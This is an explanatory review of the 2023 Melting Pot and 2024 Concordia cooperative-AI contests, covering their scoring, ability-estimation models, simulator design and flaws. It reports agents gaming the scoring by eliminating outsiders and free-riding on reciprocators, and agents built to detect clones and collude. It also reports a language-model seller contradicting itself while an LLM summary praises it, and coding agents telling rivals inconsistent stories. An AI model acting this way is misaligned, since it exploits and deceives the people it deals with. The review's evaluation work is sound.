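Another team, monkey_king, also wrote its agents by hand. Its Clean Up agents lined up by step 30 and took roles according to how many teammates had arrived. Its Prisoner's Dilemma agents tried to cooperate but switched to defecting after other players repeatedly defected against them. Hand-written rules could produce either reciprocity or aggression, depending on what each team chose.

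### Entries that learned to play

The main learning-based teams also relied on human judgement, especially in how they rewarded their agents during training. In Clean Up, the team Tess-v1 tracked which agents had cleaned in the previous ten steps and rewarded them too whenever anyone ate an apple. This dealt with the problem that self-interested agents had failed to solve in 2021. It also taught the agents where to clean, because firing at the river earned no reward unless someone ate an apple soon afterwards.

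For the Prisoner's Dilemma game, Tess-v1 gave its agents 30 points for an encounter in which they cooperated. In Territory: Rooms, however, they received 1 point for eliminating another player and 0.75 for capturing a wall, so the designers were rewarding them for attacking their neighbours.

MeltingTeam used established learning algorithms with PopArt, the component for rescaling rewards that had helped in the earlier baselines. In Clean Up, it gave every agent the group's average reward, plus a bonus for cleaning that was smaller than the reward for eating an apple. For Territory: Rooms, it trained agents in stages. A single agent first learned to break walls and explore while the other players stood idle. Two copies of it then learned to defend themselves against each other, and a last stage with three or four agents improved them only slightly. The team also tried training agents with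 background agents from the public scenarios, but this helped little and slowed training.

A third team, rookie, adapted a method from purely cooperative games. The team trained its agents to maximise the sum of their rewards, while estimating how much each agent had contributed. In Allelopathic Harvest, its agents were supposed to recognise one another by turning blue, an unpopular colour. But the team had confused the codes for red and blue, found the mistake on the last day and did badly in that game.

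Only teammates' rewards counted towards the score, which gave teams a reason to build agents that could recognise teammates. Three teams with very different methods, Marlshmallows, monkey_king and rookie, did so. MeltingTeam thought the ideal Prisoner's Dilemma strategy was to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else, but its agents could not identify teammates from images alone. It trained them to cooperate with everyone instead, because this usually earned more than defecting against everyone.

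### What happened to the outsiders

After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal agents' returns with those of the background agents and watched videos of the 12 highest-ranked teams. Teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns. The problem was particularly severe among hand-written entries.

In one video of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents cooperated to eliminate the only background agent and then shared the territory. The score did not penalize this, and because eliminated players never return, the focal agents could use the outsider's space for the rest of the episode. Under the winning team's rules, its agents pursued any outsider within reach. Some scenarios included aggressive background agents, and attacking a dangerous outsider might be defensible, but other scenarios included a visitor that did nothing.

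A second example, from Clean Up, is harder to judge. The background agents were reciprocators that would clean if a focal agent cleaned first. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, cleaned just enough to get the reciprocators to start cleaning, and then ate apples for the rest of the episode. Trivedi and colleagues do not regard this as necessarily antisocial, since the river was cleaned and everyone could benefit from the apples. But the focal agents had learned how little they needed to contribute before others would do the work, and the background agents had no defence against this because their rule for reciprocating was fixed.

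These behaviours fit the organisers' formula for cooperative intelligence better than their definition of it. Under the formula, an agent that eliminates a stranger without harming its teammates rates at least as high as one that leaves the stranger alone.

### How averaging rewarded uneven results

The two highest-ranked teams owed their places to excellent results in a few games and did very badly in others. Normalised scores have no upper limit, so one outstanding result could make up for a failure elsewhere. These invented scores show how:

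| Team | Clean Up | Prisoner's Dilemma | Territory | Allelopathic Harvest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A score of 1 equals the best earlier baseline. Team B matches or beats the baseline in three games and comes close in the fourth, but Team A wins because it scores so high in two. If each game's score were capped at 1, Team A would average 0.675 and Team B 0.975.

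An average can also hide strengths. Of the entries that Trivedi and colleagues profiled, one of the lower-ranked ones did best at Allelopathic Harvest but poorly at almost everything else.

Luck does not seem to explain the order of the teams. The confidence intervals around the leading teams' scores barely overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers discarded the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of episodes, although the gaps between teams became much smaller. The ranking therefore reflected focal return fairly reliably, but it is less clear that focal return was the right thing to measure.

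### What the organisers would change

The first of three lessons Trivedi and colleagues drew was that hand-written agents had exploited the scoring more than learned ones. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not considered what a programmer who knew about it might do. Restricting future contests to learned agents would only partly solve this, since a team can combine learning with hand-written rules for recognising teammates, as rookie did.

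The second lesson was to rank teams on each game separately, so that no team could win by excelling in only a few. In the example above, Teams A and B would each win two games, but in a field of 23, Team A would also rank far down in the two games it played poorly. The organisers also said that the final scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones, and that more varied scenarios would be harder to prepare for.

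Third, they concluded that scoring entries on several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than using focal return alone. In particular, they proposed studying the background agents' return to indicate how trained agents might affect people. DeepMind's researchers, some of whom helped organise the contest, had suggested the same secondary measure when they released Melting Pot in 2021. This return was available from every episode, so the organisers could have used it in the ranking from the start. They intended to apply these lessons in the following year's contest on Concordia.

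### Errors in two scenarios

Google DeepMind published the contest's scenarios and background agents in June 2024, with version 2.3.0 of the software. Two scenarios had been wrong, according to the release notes on Google DeepMind's *Releases* page. Clean Up scenario 20 used a "nice" variant of the intended background agent, and Territory: Rooms scenario 6 was identical to scenario 5. Version 2.4.0 corrected the first and deleted the second. DepScope's *dm-meltingpot* (2024) page dates that version to 19 December 2024, a year after the winners were announced.

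The final therefore had 50 different scenarios instead of 51, and one Territory scenario counted twice. Every team faced the same errors, but they favoured teams whose agents happened to suit the duplicated scenario. Because only two of the 51 scenarios were affected, the errors are unlikely to have changed the ranking much, though small differences between neighbouring teams are less certain.

Releasing the scenarios let other researchers check the results and find such mistakes, but it also meant that nobody could use the scenarios as a hidden test again.

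### Did the best entries have prosocial abilities?

Trivedi and colleagues had tagged each of the 51 scenarios with the abilities it seemed to require, choosing from 16 such as reciprocity and forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues used these tags to estimate the abilities behind each entry's score.

They first reduced the 16 tags to seven. "Teaching" and "sanctioning" applied to exactly the same scenarios, as did "time pressure", "partner choice" and "ostracism", so they kept one tag from each of these two groups. They also dropped every tag that was not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. The remaining tags were prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

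They then fitted a separate Bayesian model to each entry, which starts from a broad range of possible values for its abilities and narrows them in light of its scores. The model gives the entry seven abilities, *θ*₁ to *θ*₇, and a "base chance", *ρ*, all between 0 and 1. Its predicted score in a scenario is a product of seven factors:

predicted score = *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × … × *λ*₇

The factor *λ*ⱼ equals *θ*ⱼ if the scenario has tag *j*, and *ρ* if it does not. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for the lack of another. An entry that does much worse whenever a scenario calls for reciprocity gets a lower estimate for reciprocity. Actual scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, vary randomly around the prediction.

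For the winning team's best entry, Tešić and colleagues estimated a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity of 0.416. For one of the entries from another team, which they call Team 4, the estimates were 0.811 and 0.820. The formula then gives these predictions:

| Entry | Scenario with none of the seven tags | Scenario with only the reciprocity tag |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.837⁷ ≈ 0.29 | 0.837⁶ × 0.416 ≈ 0.14 |
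| Team 4 | 0.811⁷ ≈ 0.23 | 0.811⁶ × 0.820 ≈ 0.23 |

The winner has the advantage when nothing on the list is required, but its predicted score halves when reciprocity is required, while its rival's stays the same. Small differences in base chance also matter, because the formula multiplies the base chance by itself up to seven times.

Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions or cooperating with newcomers. The winning entry did, however, have a very high estimate for the visitor tag, which marks scenarios where focal agents are the minority. Several learned entries also had high base chances. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

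The evidence for this is only suggestive, partly because of how the model works. Tešić and colleagues kept only tags that went with lower scores among the 18 entries tested on 80 episodes, so those entries were bound to score higher, on the whole, where the tags were absent. And if most scenarios have few tags, most of the factors in the formula are the base chance, so any entry with a high average will tend to get a high estimate of its base chance. A high base chance could reflect general competence, such as finding the shortest route to an apple, as Tešić and colleagues acknowledge. The low estimates for reciprocity among some leading entries are more informative, because a high average does not automatically produce them.

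Even those estimates have several possible explanations. The model doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to, so if the reciprocity tag is concentrated in games where an entry did badly for other reasons, the entry will appear to lack reciprocity. Some tags apply to so few scenarios that the estimates are imprecise, and the duplicates make others ambiguous. An entry that seems good at teaching, for example, may instead be good at sanctioning. The model predicted scores poorly for several entries, and Tešić and colleagues drew conclusions about abilities only from entries where it explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. Their published table covers all entries, including those the model predicted poorly, so comparisons like the one above illustrate the method better than they rank the teams.

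The study's five authors had all worked on the contest report. Two of them, Rakshit Trivedi and Joel Leibo, had organised the contest, and a third had served on its advisory board. Their criticism carries some weight because they had little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own competition. They also published their code and data so that others could check the study. They recommended that future contests use tags that overlap less and apply to more scenarios, and that later models account for the game each scenario belongs to.

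## How Concordia simulates social situations in text

For their next contest, the organisers switched to Concordia, which simulates social situations in text and has no map, pixels or built-in score. Agents use a language model to describe in ordinary sentences what they want to do. A part of the program called the game master, which usually also relies on a language model, then determines what happens. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced the library in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Five of the paper's ten authors had also worked on Melting Pot 2.0 (Agapiou and colleagues).

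### Why the team turned to language models

Melting Pot's agents start each game from scratch and cannot talk. To study how a rumour about a dishonest trader spreads, a researcher would have to program the market, choose the rewards and hope that gossip emerged.

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about traders, prices and reputations. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues proposed using them to "apply common sense to situations", recall general knowledge, and communicate with other agents and the researchers watching. They presented Concordia as a new form of agent-based modelling, a method in which social scientists program many simple individuals and observe the resulting patterns.

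Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, argue that this method had been held back by simplifying assumptions, since modellers often treated people as reward-maximisers and reduced their surroundings to a few variables. Concordia's agents need no numerical reward. They continue a text in a way that fits their identity and experience, which the developers call "pattern completion". According to the developers, this lets agents gossip about people's identities and negotiate arbitrary social norms, among other things.

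The change makes it harder to trace why an agent behaves as it does. A researcher using Melting Pot can look up the reward that shaped an agent, but much of a Concordia agent's behaviour comes from the language model's training data, which users usually cannot inspect.

### One turn at a fruit stall

In September 2024 the developers added an environment in which agents bargain for fruit, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025). In an invented example of such a scene, Mira has paid 2 coins for a basket of pears that is worth 6 coins to Tom, who has 5. The situation is mixed-motive because any price above 2 and up to 5 coins leaves both better off than no sale, but every extra coin Mira gets is a coin Tom loses.

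1. Tom receives an observation from the game master: Mira is asking 5 coins for the pears. His memory stores the sentence.
2. Tom's components, the modules that make up an agent, look up earlier events. Some take the latest observations. Others search by meaning, using a program called a text embedder that converts sentences into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The search finds that Mira sold a basket to Tom's neighbour for 3 coins last week.
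3. Each "context" component contributes a piece of text, often by putting a question to the language model. One might report that the market is about to close, another that Tom is thrifty but dislikes quarrels.
4. A single "acting" component combines these texts into a prompt and asks what Tom does next. The model replies that Tom offers 3 coins and mentions what his neighbour paid.
5. The game master treats this reply as an attempt. It checks whether the attempt is possible and writes down what actually happens, which here is that Tom makes the offer. It should not add that Mira accepts, because players' voluntary choices are their own.
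6. The game master decides who notices. Mira hears the offer, a stallholder across the square might see only that the two are talking, and a player at home receives nothing.

Mira then takes her turn and asks for 4 coins. If Tom agrees, the game master moves the coins and the pears, and Mira and Tom each gain 2. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), which compares MARL with a Concordia simulation of the same question, calls tracking such quantities the game master's most important responsibility. If Tom tried to pay 6 coins, the game master should stop him.

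In slightly simplified notation, the 2023 paper's account of steps 4 and 5 is:

*a* ~ *p*(· | *f*ₐ(*z*))

*e* ~ *p*(· | *f*ₑ(*z*′), *a*)

- *p* is the language model's probability distribution over possible replies, and ~ means "drawn at random from".
- *z* is the text from Tom's components, and *z*′ the text from the game master's.
- *f*ₐ and *f*ₑ are the functions that arrange those texts into prompts.
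- *a* is the action Tom attempts, and *e* is the event that follows.

Both steps involve a random draw, so the same scene can end in a sale at 3 coins on one run and no sale on the next. Researchers need many runs to identify a typical outcome.

### "A person such as I"

The example agents in *A library for generative social simulation*, the project's introductory page, choose their actions by answering three questions: what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like that does in such a situation. The questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who argued that people often act by matching a rule to their role and circumstances. They called this the "logic of appropriateness" and contrasted it with a "logic of consequences", in which people compare the results they expect from each option.

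Reinforcement learning is closer to the logic of consequences. A trained agent in Tom's place would learn over thousands of trades which offers brought the highest reward, whereas a Concordia agent acts on a language model's answer to the question of what a thrifty, polite customer would do. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues worked from the hypothesis that a model trained on a vast amount of human culture could answer such questions reasonably. Users who prefer a more calculating agent can choose a "rational actor" from the library.

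Because of the three questions, an agent's behavior depends heavily on how its character is described. If a researcher describes Tom as fair-minded, Tom will probably offer to split the difference. If Concordia agents share gains fairly, that might then reflect their descriptions more than what the model would do without them. Tests of cooperation therefore need to control who writes the character descriptions and what they contain.

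### What a user can change

Concordia includes working versions of most parts, and users can replace any of them. Users must provide their own access to a language model and a text embedder.

| Part | Supplied with the library | What users can change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Ready-made agents, known as prefabs, and a collection of components | Personality, goals, reasoning steps and the acting component |
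| Memory | A store of past events that agents can search by meaning | Starting memories, the search method and the embedder |
| Game master | Prefabs for uses such as conversations and simulations set in a particular time and place | The rules, what it tracks and who observes each event |
| Engine, which runs the turns | Versions for turn-based, simultaneous and asynchronous play | The choice of engine and, in turn-based play, the order of turns |
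| Language model | Code for connecting to several providers | Any model that can generate text through a programming interface |

Components can combine Python code with calls to a language model. In the fruit scene, a user could write code to count the coins and use the model to describe the market. Since August 2025, the library has included a marketplace component that handles trades between buyers and sellers.

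This modular design helps researchers find out why an agent fails. If Tom never closes a deal, they can replace his planning component, leave everything else alone and run the scene again.

### Version 2.0 and the project in 2026

Google DeepMind released Concordia 2.0 on 4 July 2025. Its main change was to build game masters the same way as players. Both are now "entities", containers whose behaviour depends on the components a user puts in them. An entity can also represent a company or a court. The release introduced prefabs and separate engines for turn-based and simultaneous play, and it let users save a simulation partway through and resume it. The Cooperative AI Foundation publicised version 2.0 on its blog on 21 August.

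Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues compare the new design to Unity, a commercial video game engine. Engineers write the components, and designers assemble them into scenarios, often without writing new component code. The paper also uses a theory of tabletop role-playing games to distinguish three kinds of user. "Evaluationists" want a fair test of AI systems, "Dramatists" want a good story, and "Simulationists" want a realistic model of the world.

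The developers acknowledge that no single scenario can serve all three aims equally well. A sudden thunderstorm that forces Mira to sell quickly might improve the story, but it would make a contest unfair if only one team's agents faced it.

New versions of Concordia came out in January, February and March 2026. Version 2.4.0, dated 6 March, added the asynchronous engine, which suits simulated social media, and an interface for pausing and editing a simulation as it runs. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) describes a no-code interface that still used version 2.4.0 in July, with two small patches to the game master. Concordia is "not an officially supported Google product", according to its introductory page, so outside users have no guarantee of maintenance.

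### When the game master gets it wrong

A fixed program determines whether cleaning removes dirt from the river in Melting Pot, but whether Tom's coins reach Mira in Concordia may depend on how a language model interprets a sentence. In 2024 the developers rewrote one of the game master's prompts to reduce what they called "GM equivocation". This presumably meant vague rulings, such as one that Tom and Mira are close to a deal when the researcher needs to know whether they made one.

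Google DeepMind's release notes for Concordia record several other problems that could affect a bargaining scene:

- Before version 2.3.0, the memory store could discard an action identical to one from an earlier round, and the game master would then use out-of-date information. If Tom repeated his offer of 3 coins, it might have ruled on the wrong event.
- Before version 2.2.0, an acting component returned zero when it expected a number and could not read the agent's reply. An offer written as "three coins" could have become an offer of nothing. The component now marks such a reply as "not a number".
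- Version 2.4.0 lets users stop the language model from writing observations, in order to prevent "information leakage". In the fruit scene, a leak might tell Tom that Mira paid only 2 coins.

The first two were ordinary programming errors, which the developers corrected. The leak comes from giving a language model access to everyone's secrets and asking it to tell each player only some of them. One remedy is to give the model less to do, as the developers did in version 2.1.0 when they replaced some of the model calls that produced and distributed observations with simple text editing.

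But code can only handle actions that its author anticipated. If Tom offers to sweep the stall in return for a discount, fixed trading rules may be unable to process the offer, whereas a language model can respond sensibly. Researchers who want reliable measurements therefore have to give up some of the open-endedness that made Concordia attractive. A reasonable compromise is to use code for every quantity that affects the score and let the model handle the rest.

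### Results that depend on settings

Even when the game master makes no mistakes, small technical choices can change the outcome. One is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. At temperature *T*, the model raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose Mira's answer to an offer comes down to a single word, and at temperature 1 she accepts with probability 0.7 and refuses with probability 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the probability of refusal is

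0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 0.16

Concordia's default temperature rose from 0.5 to 1 in January 2026. In this example, the change would nearly double the rate of refusals without any change to Mira's character. The library had already been using a temperature of 1 for all OpenAI models since August 2025, because GPT-5 crashed at any other value. Between those dates, anyone who compared OpenAI models with other companies' models on the default settings would also have been comparing different temperatures.

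Models also differ in how they run the simulated world. The developers noticed that some were more likely than others to end a scene early, and gave users more control over when this could happen. If the same model runs both the agents and the game master, replacing it changes both at once, so a researcher cannot tell which change caused a different result. Version 2.3.0 made this problem easier to avoid by letting users of Concordia's general-purpose simulation choose a different model for the game master.

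Changes to memory can have similar effects. In October 2024 a widely used component stopped favouring recent or important memories when it searched for similar ones. The developers warned that this might change agents' behaviour, in a note reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Version 2.4.0 removed the search for relevant memories from the basic agent because it did not help much and could cause confusion. In the fruit scene, the basic agent might no longer recall what Tom's neighbour paid unless the sale was among its recent observations.

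A result from Concordia is hard to interpret without knowing which version, models, prompts and settings produced it. A conclusion is more convincing if it holds when researchers reword the prompts and try several models.

### Plausible text as evidence about people

Suppose a researcher simulates 200 sales and finds that Tom pays less, on average, when he remembers his neighbour's price. If the researcher randomly chose which runs included that memory, this is good evidence that the memory lowers prices in the simulation. It doesn't show that human shoppers would behave the same way, however natural the dialogue sounds.

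Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues defended the method by comparing it to laboratory experiments. Psychologists can learn from an experiment without explaining how each participant's brain works, and researchers can likewise compare groups of simulations without explaining the language model. This comparison answers the complaint that language models are too opaque to be useful. It does less to show that the simulations are realistic, because simulated shoppers, unlike laboratory participants, are not people and may differ from them in ways nobody has yet noticed.

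The 2023 paper acknowledged this problem, warning that small changes in wording can affect results, that models may misrepresent some groups, and that a model may already have seen the studies researchers use to check it. If a simulation reproduces a famous bargaining experiment, the model might only be repeating results from its training data. Human data collected after the model was trained would be a much better test.

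Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues also saw no reason to expect a model to be equally accurate on every topic or for every population. They recommended drawing on several kinds of evidence, including evidence from subject experts and the populations a simulation represents. They thought researchers could use Concordia to clarify their own beliefs about a social phenomenon even without such evidence.

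The 2025 paper lists "predictive validity", meaning predictions that researchers can check against real outcomes, among the goals a Simulationist might pursue. It describes how someone might build a more realistic simulation, but it does not compare Concordia's output with human behaviour and so gives no evidence that anyone has built one.

Realism matters less when the aim is to test AI agents, because the test is meant to study the agents' own behaviour. If an agent lies to Mira about what the neighbour paid, the lie is evidence about the agent whether or not a human shopper would have lied. The game master must still rule consistently, and the agent's partners must resemble those it will meet in use. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 contest, which used Concordia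 in this way.

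## The 2024 Concordia contest and what it measured

Entrants in the Concordia contest had to build a language-model agent that could handle social situations it had never encountered. They had from 15 September to 15 November 2024 to develop it, submitted final versions by 19 November and learned the results at NeurIPS in December. CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), posted on the website of an MIT research centre, is a call for agents that can play people who need to cooperate "in groups that also contain strangers".

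*Concordia Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of the results, says the main goal was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models, and the second was to find out which agent designs cooperate better. These priorities may help explain why the organisers accepted some compromises in the test, above all the rule that every agent had to run on the same small language model.

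### One model for every agent

Smith and colleagues describe an agent's behaviour, *π*, with a short formula:

*π* = LLM(*f*(*o*))

- *o* is what the agent observes.
- *f* is the scaffold, the code that turns observations into a prompt.
- LLM is the language model that replies to the prompt.

Entrants submitted only the scaffold, *f*. The organisers supplied the model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A scaffold could store memories, do arithmetic, enforce logical rules and call the model repeatedly, up to a fixed number of times per step. It could not contact outside services or databases.

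This allowed very different designs. One agent, based on the idea that people dislike losses more than they like gains, gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss. Another calculated the value of its options with a Python function. A third, MegaMind, picked one of several "expert" personalities to suit the agents it was facing.

The organisers wanted to keep the contest affordable and stop teams with bigger budgets from winning by paying for a stronger model. They also wanted score differences to reflect the scaffolds. They compared several models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and judged that Gemma 2 performed best for its price.

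Of the 20 teams that answered a survey after the contest, 14 said limited computing resources had held them back. Some entrants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted their baselines.

Because the rule barred entrants from retraining the model or choosing a better one, the contest could not show how much of the agents' difficulty came from Gemma 2 itself. The scaffolds might also rank differently on another model, since a prompt that demands several steps of strategic reasoning could confuse a small model but help a large one.

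The model seems to have mattered a good deal. Smith and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, and entrants named its behaviour and reasoning as their hardest problem. Some found that an agent would say one thing in conversation and then do another. In one haggling scene, a seller called Maeve says that because she paid two coins for each apple, she is willing to sell them for one and a half. She later offers one and a quarter, and both prices would lose her money if she was telling the truth about her costs.

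Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise such scenes, and its summary praises Maeve's adaptability and cooperative intent. They also used a language model to rate agents for traits such as fairness and empathy. Agents with higher ratings tended to score higher, but Maeve's case is a reason to treat the ratings cautiously.

### Five social dilemmas in text

The contest used five substrates:

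| Substrate | What the players do | Where interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants discuss strategy, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Breaking an agreement can pay in the short run |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Everyone wants company, but they prefer different pubs |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants negotiate prices over several rounds | Both sides gain from a deal, but each wants a better price |
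| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages | A worker who stays on the job earns wages while others strike |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Elders must agree with each other and keep influential villagers at home on side |

During development, entrants could test an agent on public scenarios once a day. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, compared with 51 the year before. The organisers created the held-out scenarios by changing the time, place and number of players, and by adding unfamiliar background agents. Entrants therefore knew what kinds of dilemma to expect, but not the details.

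As in Melting Pot, the scenarios included resident and visitor modes. The designers based the background agents on familiar human habits, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only when others do. Most populations were open to cooperation, but the organisers included a few that were not, to check whether an agent would protect itself.

The most important change from 2023 was that each team had to use the same agent in every scenario. The 2023 winners had written a separate program for each game. In Concordia, the same agent might play a merchant in one scenario and a striking worker in the next. The organisers also gave each character its own memories, personality and social position, and entrants could not tailor their agents to these in advance.

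Teams could still influence an agent's personality through the scaffold. One team searched for personality traits that improved its agent's results and added them to the prompt, so the agent's behaviour depended on those traits as well as on the organisers' character descriptions.

### Two accounts of the score

Smith and colleagues set out an ideal way of measuring cooperation and then describe how the contest worked in practice. The two differ.

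In the ideal version, the designers sort the possible strategies in a scenario into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, then score the focal agent by the proportion of all players who end up cooperating together. This improves on the focal per-capita return used in 2023 because it accounts for the background agents' behaviour and avoids the old problem of comparing the value of one person's gain with another's.

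The contest scored agents on their individual returns. A reward model based on a language model turned the outcome of each scenario into numbers, using criteria specific to that substrate. The organisers relied on the scenarios' design to make these returns a good measure of cooperation, since an agent was supposed to do well only if it found opportunities for mutual gain. The 2023 contest relied on much the same assumption.

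Mira's pears cost her 2 coins and were worth 6 to Tom. Selling them for 3 coins or for 5 would be equally cooperative, because either price leaves both of them better off, but Mira would gain 1 coin at the first price and 3 at the second. A score based on individual returns therefore rewards hard bargaining as well as cooperation, as long as the bargaining does not prevent a deal.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenarios contained many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. They told entrants to build agents that would cooperate while avoiding irrational losses. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from raising the welfare of everyone in the scenario.

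The organisers applied only in part the lessons that Trivedi and colleagues had drawn from the 2023 contest:

| Lesson from 2023 | What happened in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Hand-written programs exploited the scoring | One agent had to play every scenario, although teams could still write rules into it |
| Teams could win by excelling in a few games | The main ranking counted wins and ignored their size, but it still combined all the substrates |
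| Several measures of welfare would discourage antisocial behaviour | The ideal score covered all the players, but the ranking used the agent's own returns |
| The final scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones | The settings and partners changed, but the five dilemmas did not |

Agents in resident mode could still exploit an old loophole by recognising copies of themselves and treating everyone else differently. Two teams tried this. Sherlock, which finished 23rd, looked for "colluders" and changed strategy depending on whether it found any. Secret AIgent, which finished 20th, included a mechanism for detecting clones. Recognising a teammate from its conversation may have been too hard for a small model.

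### An average score of 0.426

The average score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Smith and colleagues placed each return on a scale from 0, the theoretical minimum for that scenario, to 1, the theoretical maximum. In the 2023 contest, a score of 1 meant matching the best earlier baseline, so the two contests' scores are not comparable.

The 0.426 score also does not mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time. Scores ranged from well below half of the maximum in most scenarios to nearly 90% in one. Part of that variation may come from the scale, because the theoretical maximum may be easy to approach in one scenario and almost unattainable in another.

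Before the contest, the organisers tagged each substrate with the abilities it seemed to require, so that they could find out what made scenarios hard. Average scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions, or discouraging antisocial behaviour (which the study's summary calls norm enforcement). Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the test measures what it was meant to, since a test of cooperation should be harder when it demands more cooperation.

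Choosing the tags in advance was good practice, because nobody could adjust them to fit the results. But there were eight tags and only five substrates. In the published list, coordination, hidden information and social networks apply only to Pub Coordination, convention following applies only to Reality Show, and persuasion applies to every substrate except Haggling. If all the scenarios in a substrate share its tags, the scores cannot determine eight separate effects, and the estimates depend partly on the statistical model's starting assumptions. A "coordination" effect might just mean that Pub Coordination was difficult for some other reason, such as keeping track of which pubs had closed.

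The conclusion that agents were bad at persuasion is therefore less secure than the finding that they did worse in some substrates than in others. NeurIPS's official summary, *The Concordia Contest*, also lists promise-keeping, reciprocity and partner choice among the skills the contest set out to test. None of these has a tag, so the study has no estimate of how well agents did at them.

Smith and colleagues also estimated each agent's abilities, using the method that Tešić and colleagues applied to the 2023 results but adding the substrate to the model. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the organisers' baseline, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. As before, the researchers kept only tags that were associated with lower scores. For some agents, the model's predictions were less accurate than a simple average.

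Programming skill may also have affected the results. In the survey, teams that rated themselves highly at coding tended to finish higher (the correlation between skill and rank was −0.81, first place being 1). Self-rated skill in machine learning had almost no relationship with rank. This is weak evidence, since there were at most 20 teams and no independent measure of skill, but it fits entrants' complaints that Concordia was hard to learn and its tutorials contained errors.

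### Limits of the test, and how much has changed since

Smith and colleagues name three main limits. First, several entrants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than in the final evaluation. Their agents may have fitted the public scenarios too closely, in which case the low average reflects how teams prepared more than what language models could do. Second, all the results come from one model. Third, the 14 text scenarios cover only a small part of the situations in which agents might need to cooperate.

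The paper describing Gemma 2 dates from July 2024, so the model was new when the contest began but is now almost two and a half years old. It was also small for its time. The contest's results show what 25 teams could achieve with it, and they are a poor guide to agents built on the much stronger models of late 2026.

Rerunning the contest's scenarios with current models would show how well the results still hold, but nobody seems to have published such a test. More recent studies use other tasks. Emanuel Tewolde, who took part in the Concordia contest, has since introduced CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that sustain cooperation between language-model agents. His *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents CoopEval as a way to learn which rules and arrangements lead to good outcomes. The framework shifts the focus from an agent's skill to the conditions around it.

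*SCARCE* (2026) examined coding agents that compete for scarce resources by bidding and negotiating over private channels. Some offered concessions in return for future favours, gave way to a rival with an urgent deadline, or agreed to take turns. Others told different agents inconsistent stories to get the outcome they wanted. These agents routinely used persuasion and negotiation, two of the weak points in the 2024 contest, though not always for cooperative ends. The tasks differ too much from Concordia's to show how the same agents would score there.

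### How Elo ranking works

The organisers ranked agents by Elo, a system that chess players use. Each agent has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result when they are compared. Hugging Face's *elo calculation* contains a typical version in code. On the usual scale, the expected score of agent A against agent B is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes by *K* × (result − *E*), where *K* is a constant that determines how far one result can move a rating.

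MegaMind led the first round with a rating of 1588, and the organisers' baseline, called rational_agent, had 1477. The difference is 111 points, so MegaMind's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−111/400)) ≈ 0.65

If *K* were 32, MegaMind would gain about 11 points for a win and lose about 21 for a defeat, because ratings change more after an upset than after an expected result.

The agents did not play one another in the first round, so a win over another agent presumably meant getting a higher score in the same scenario. Smith and colleagues chose Elo because randomised settings made raw scores hard to compare. Elo also limited the effect of a few very large wins, because a narrow win counts as much as a huge one.

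The ratings in the Concordia contest were close together. First and last place were only 176 points apart, which gives the top agent an expected score of about 0.73 against the bottom one. Fifth place, the last place to qualify for the final, was 4 points ahead of sixth. That gap gives an expected score of 0.506, which is almost even.

### Did 15 agents beat the baseline, or five?

The Cooperative AI Foundation says that 15 submissions performed better than its highest baseline. Smith and colleagues found that only five did significantly better than rational_agent. Both figures are consistent with the data.

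In the Elo table, the rational_agent baseline ranks 16th, behind 15 submissions. The lowest of these had 1480 points, 3 more than the baseline, and another run of the contest could easily have reversed their order. Two other submissions were only a point below the baseline.

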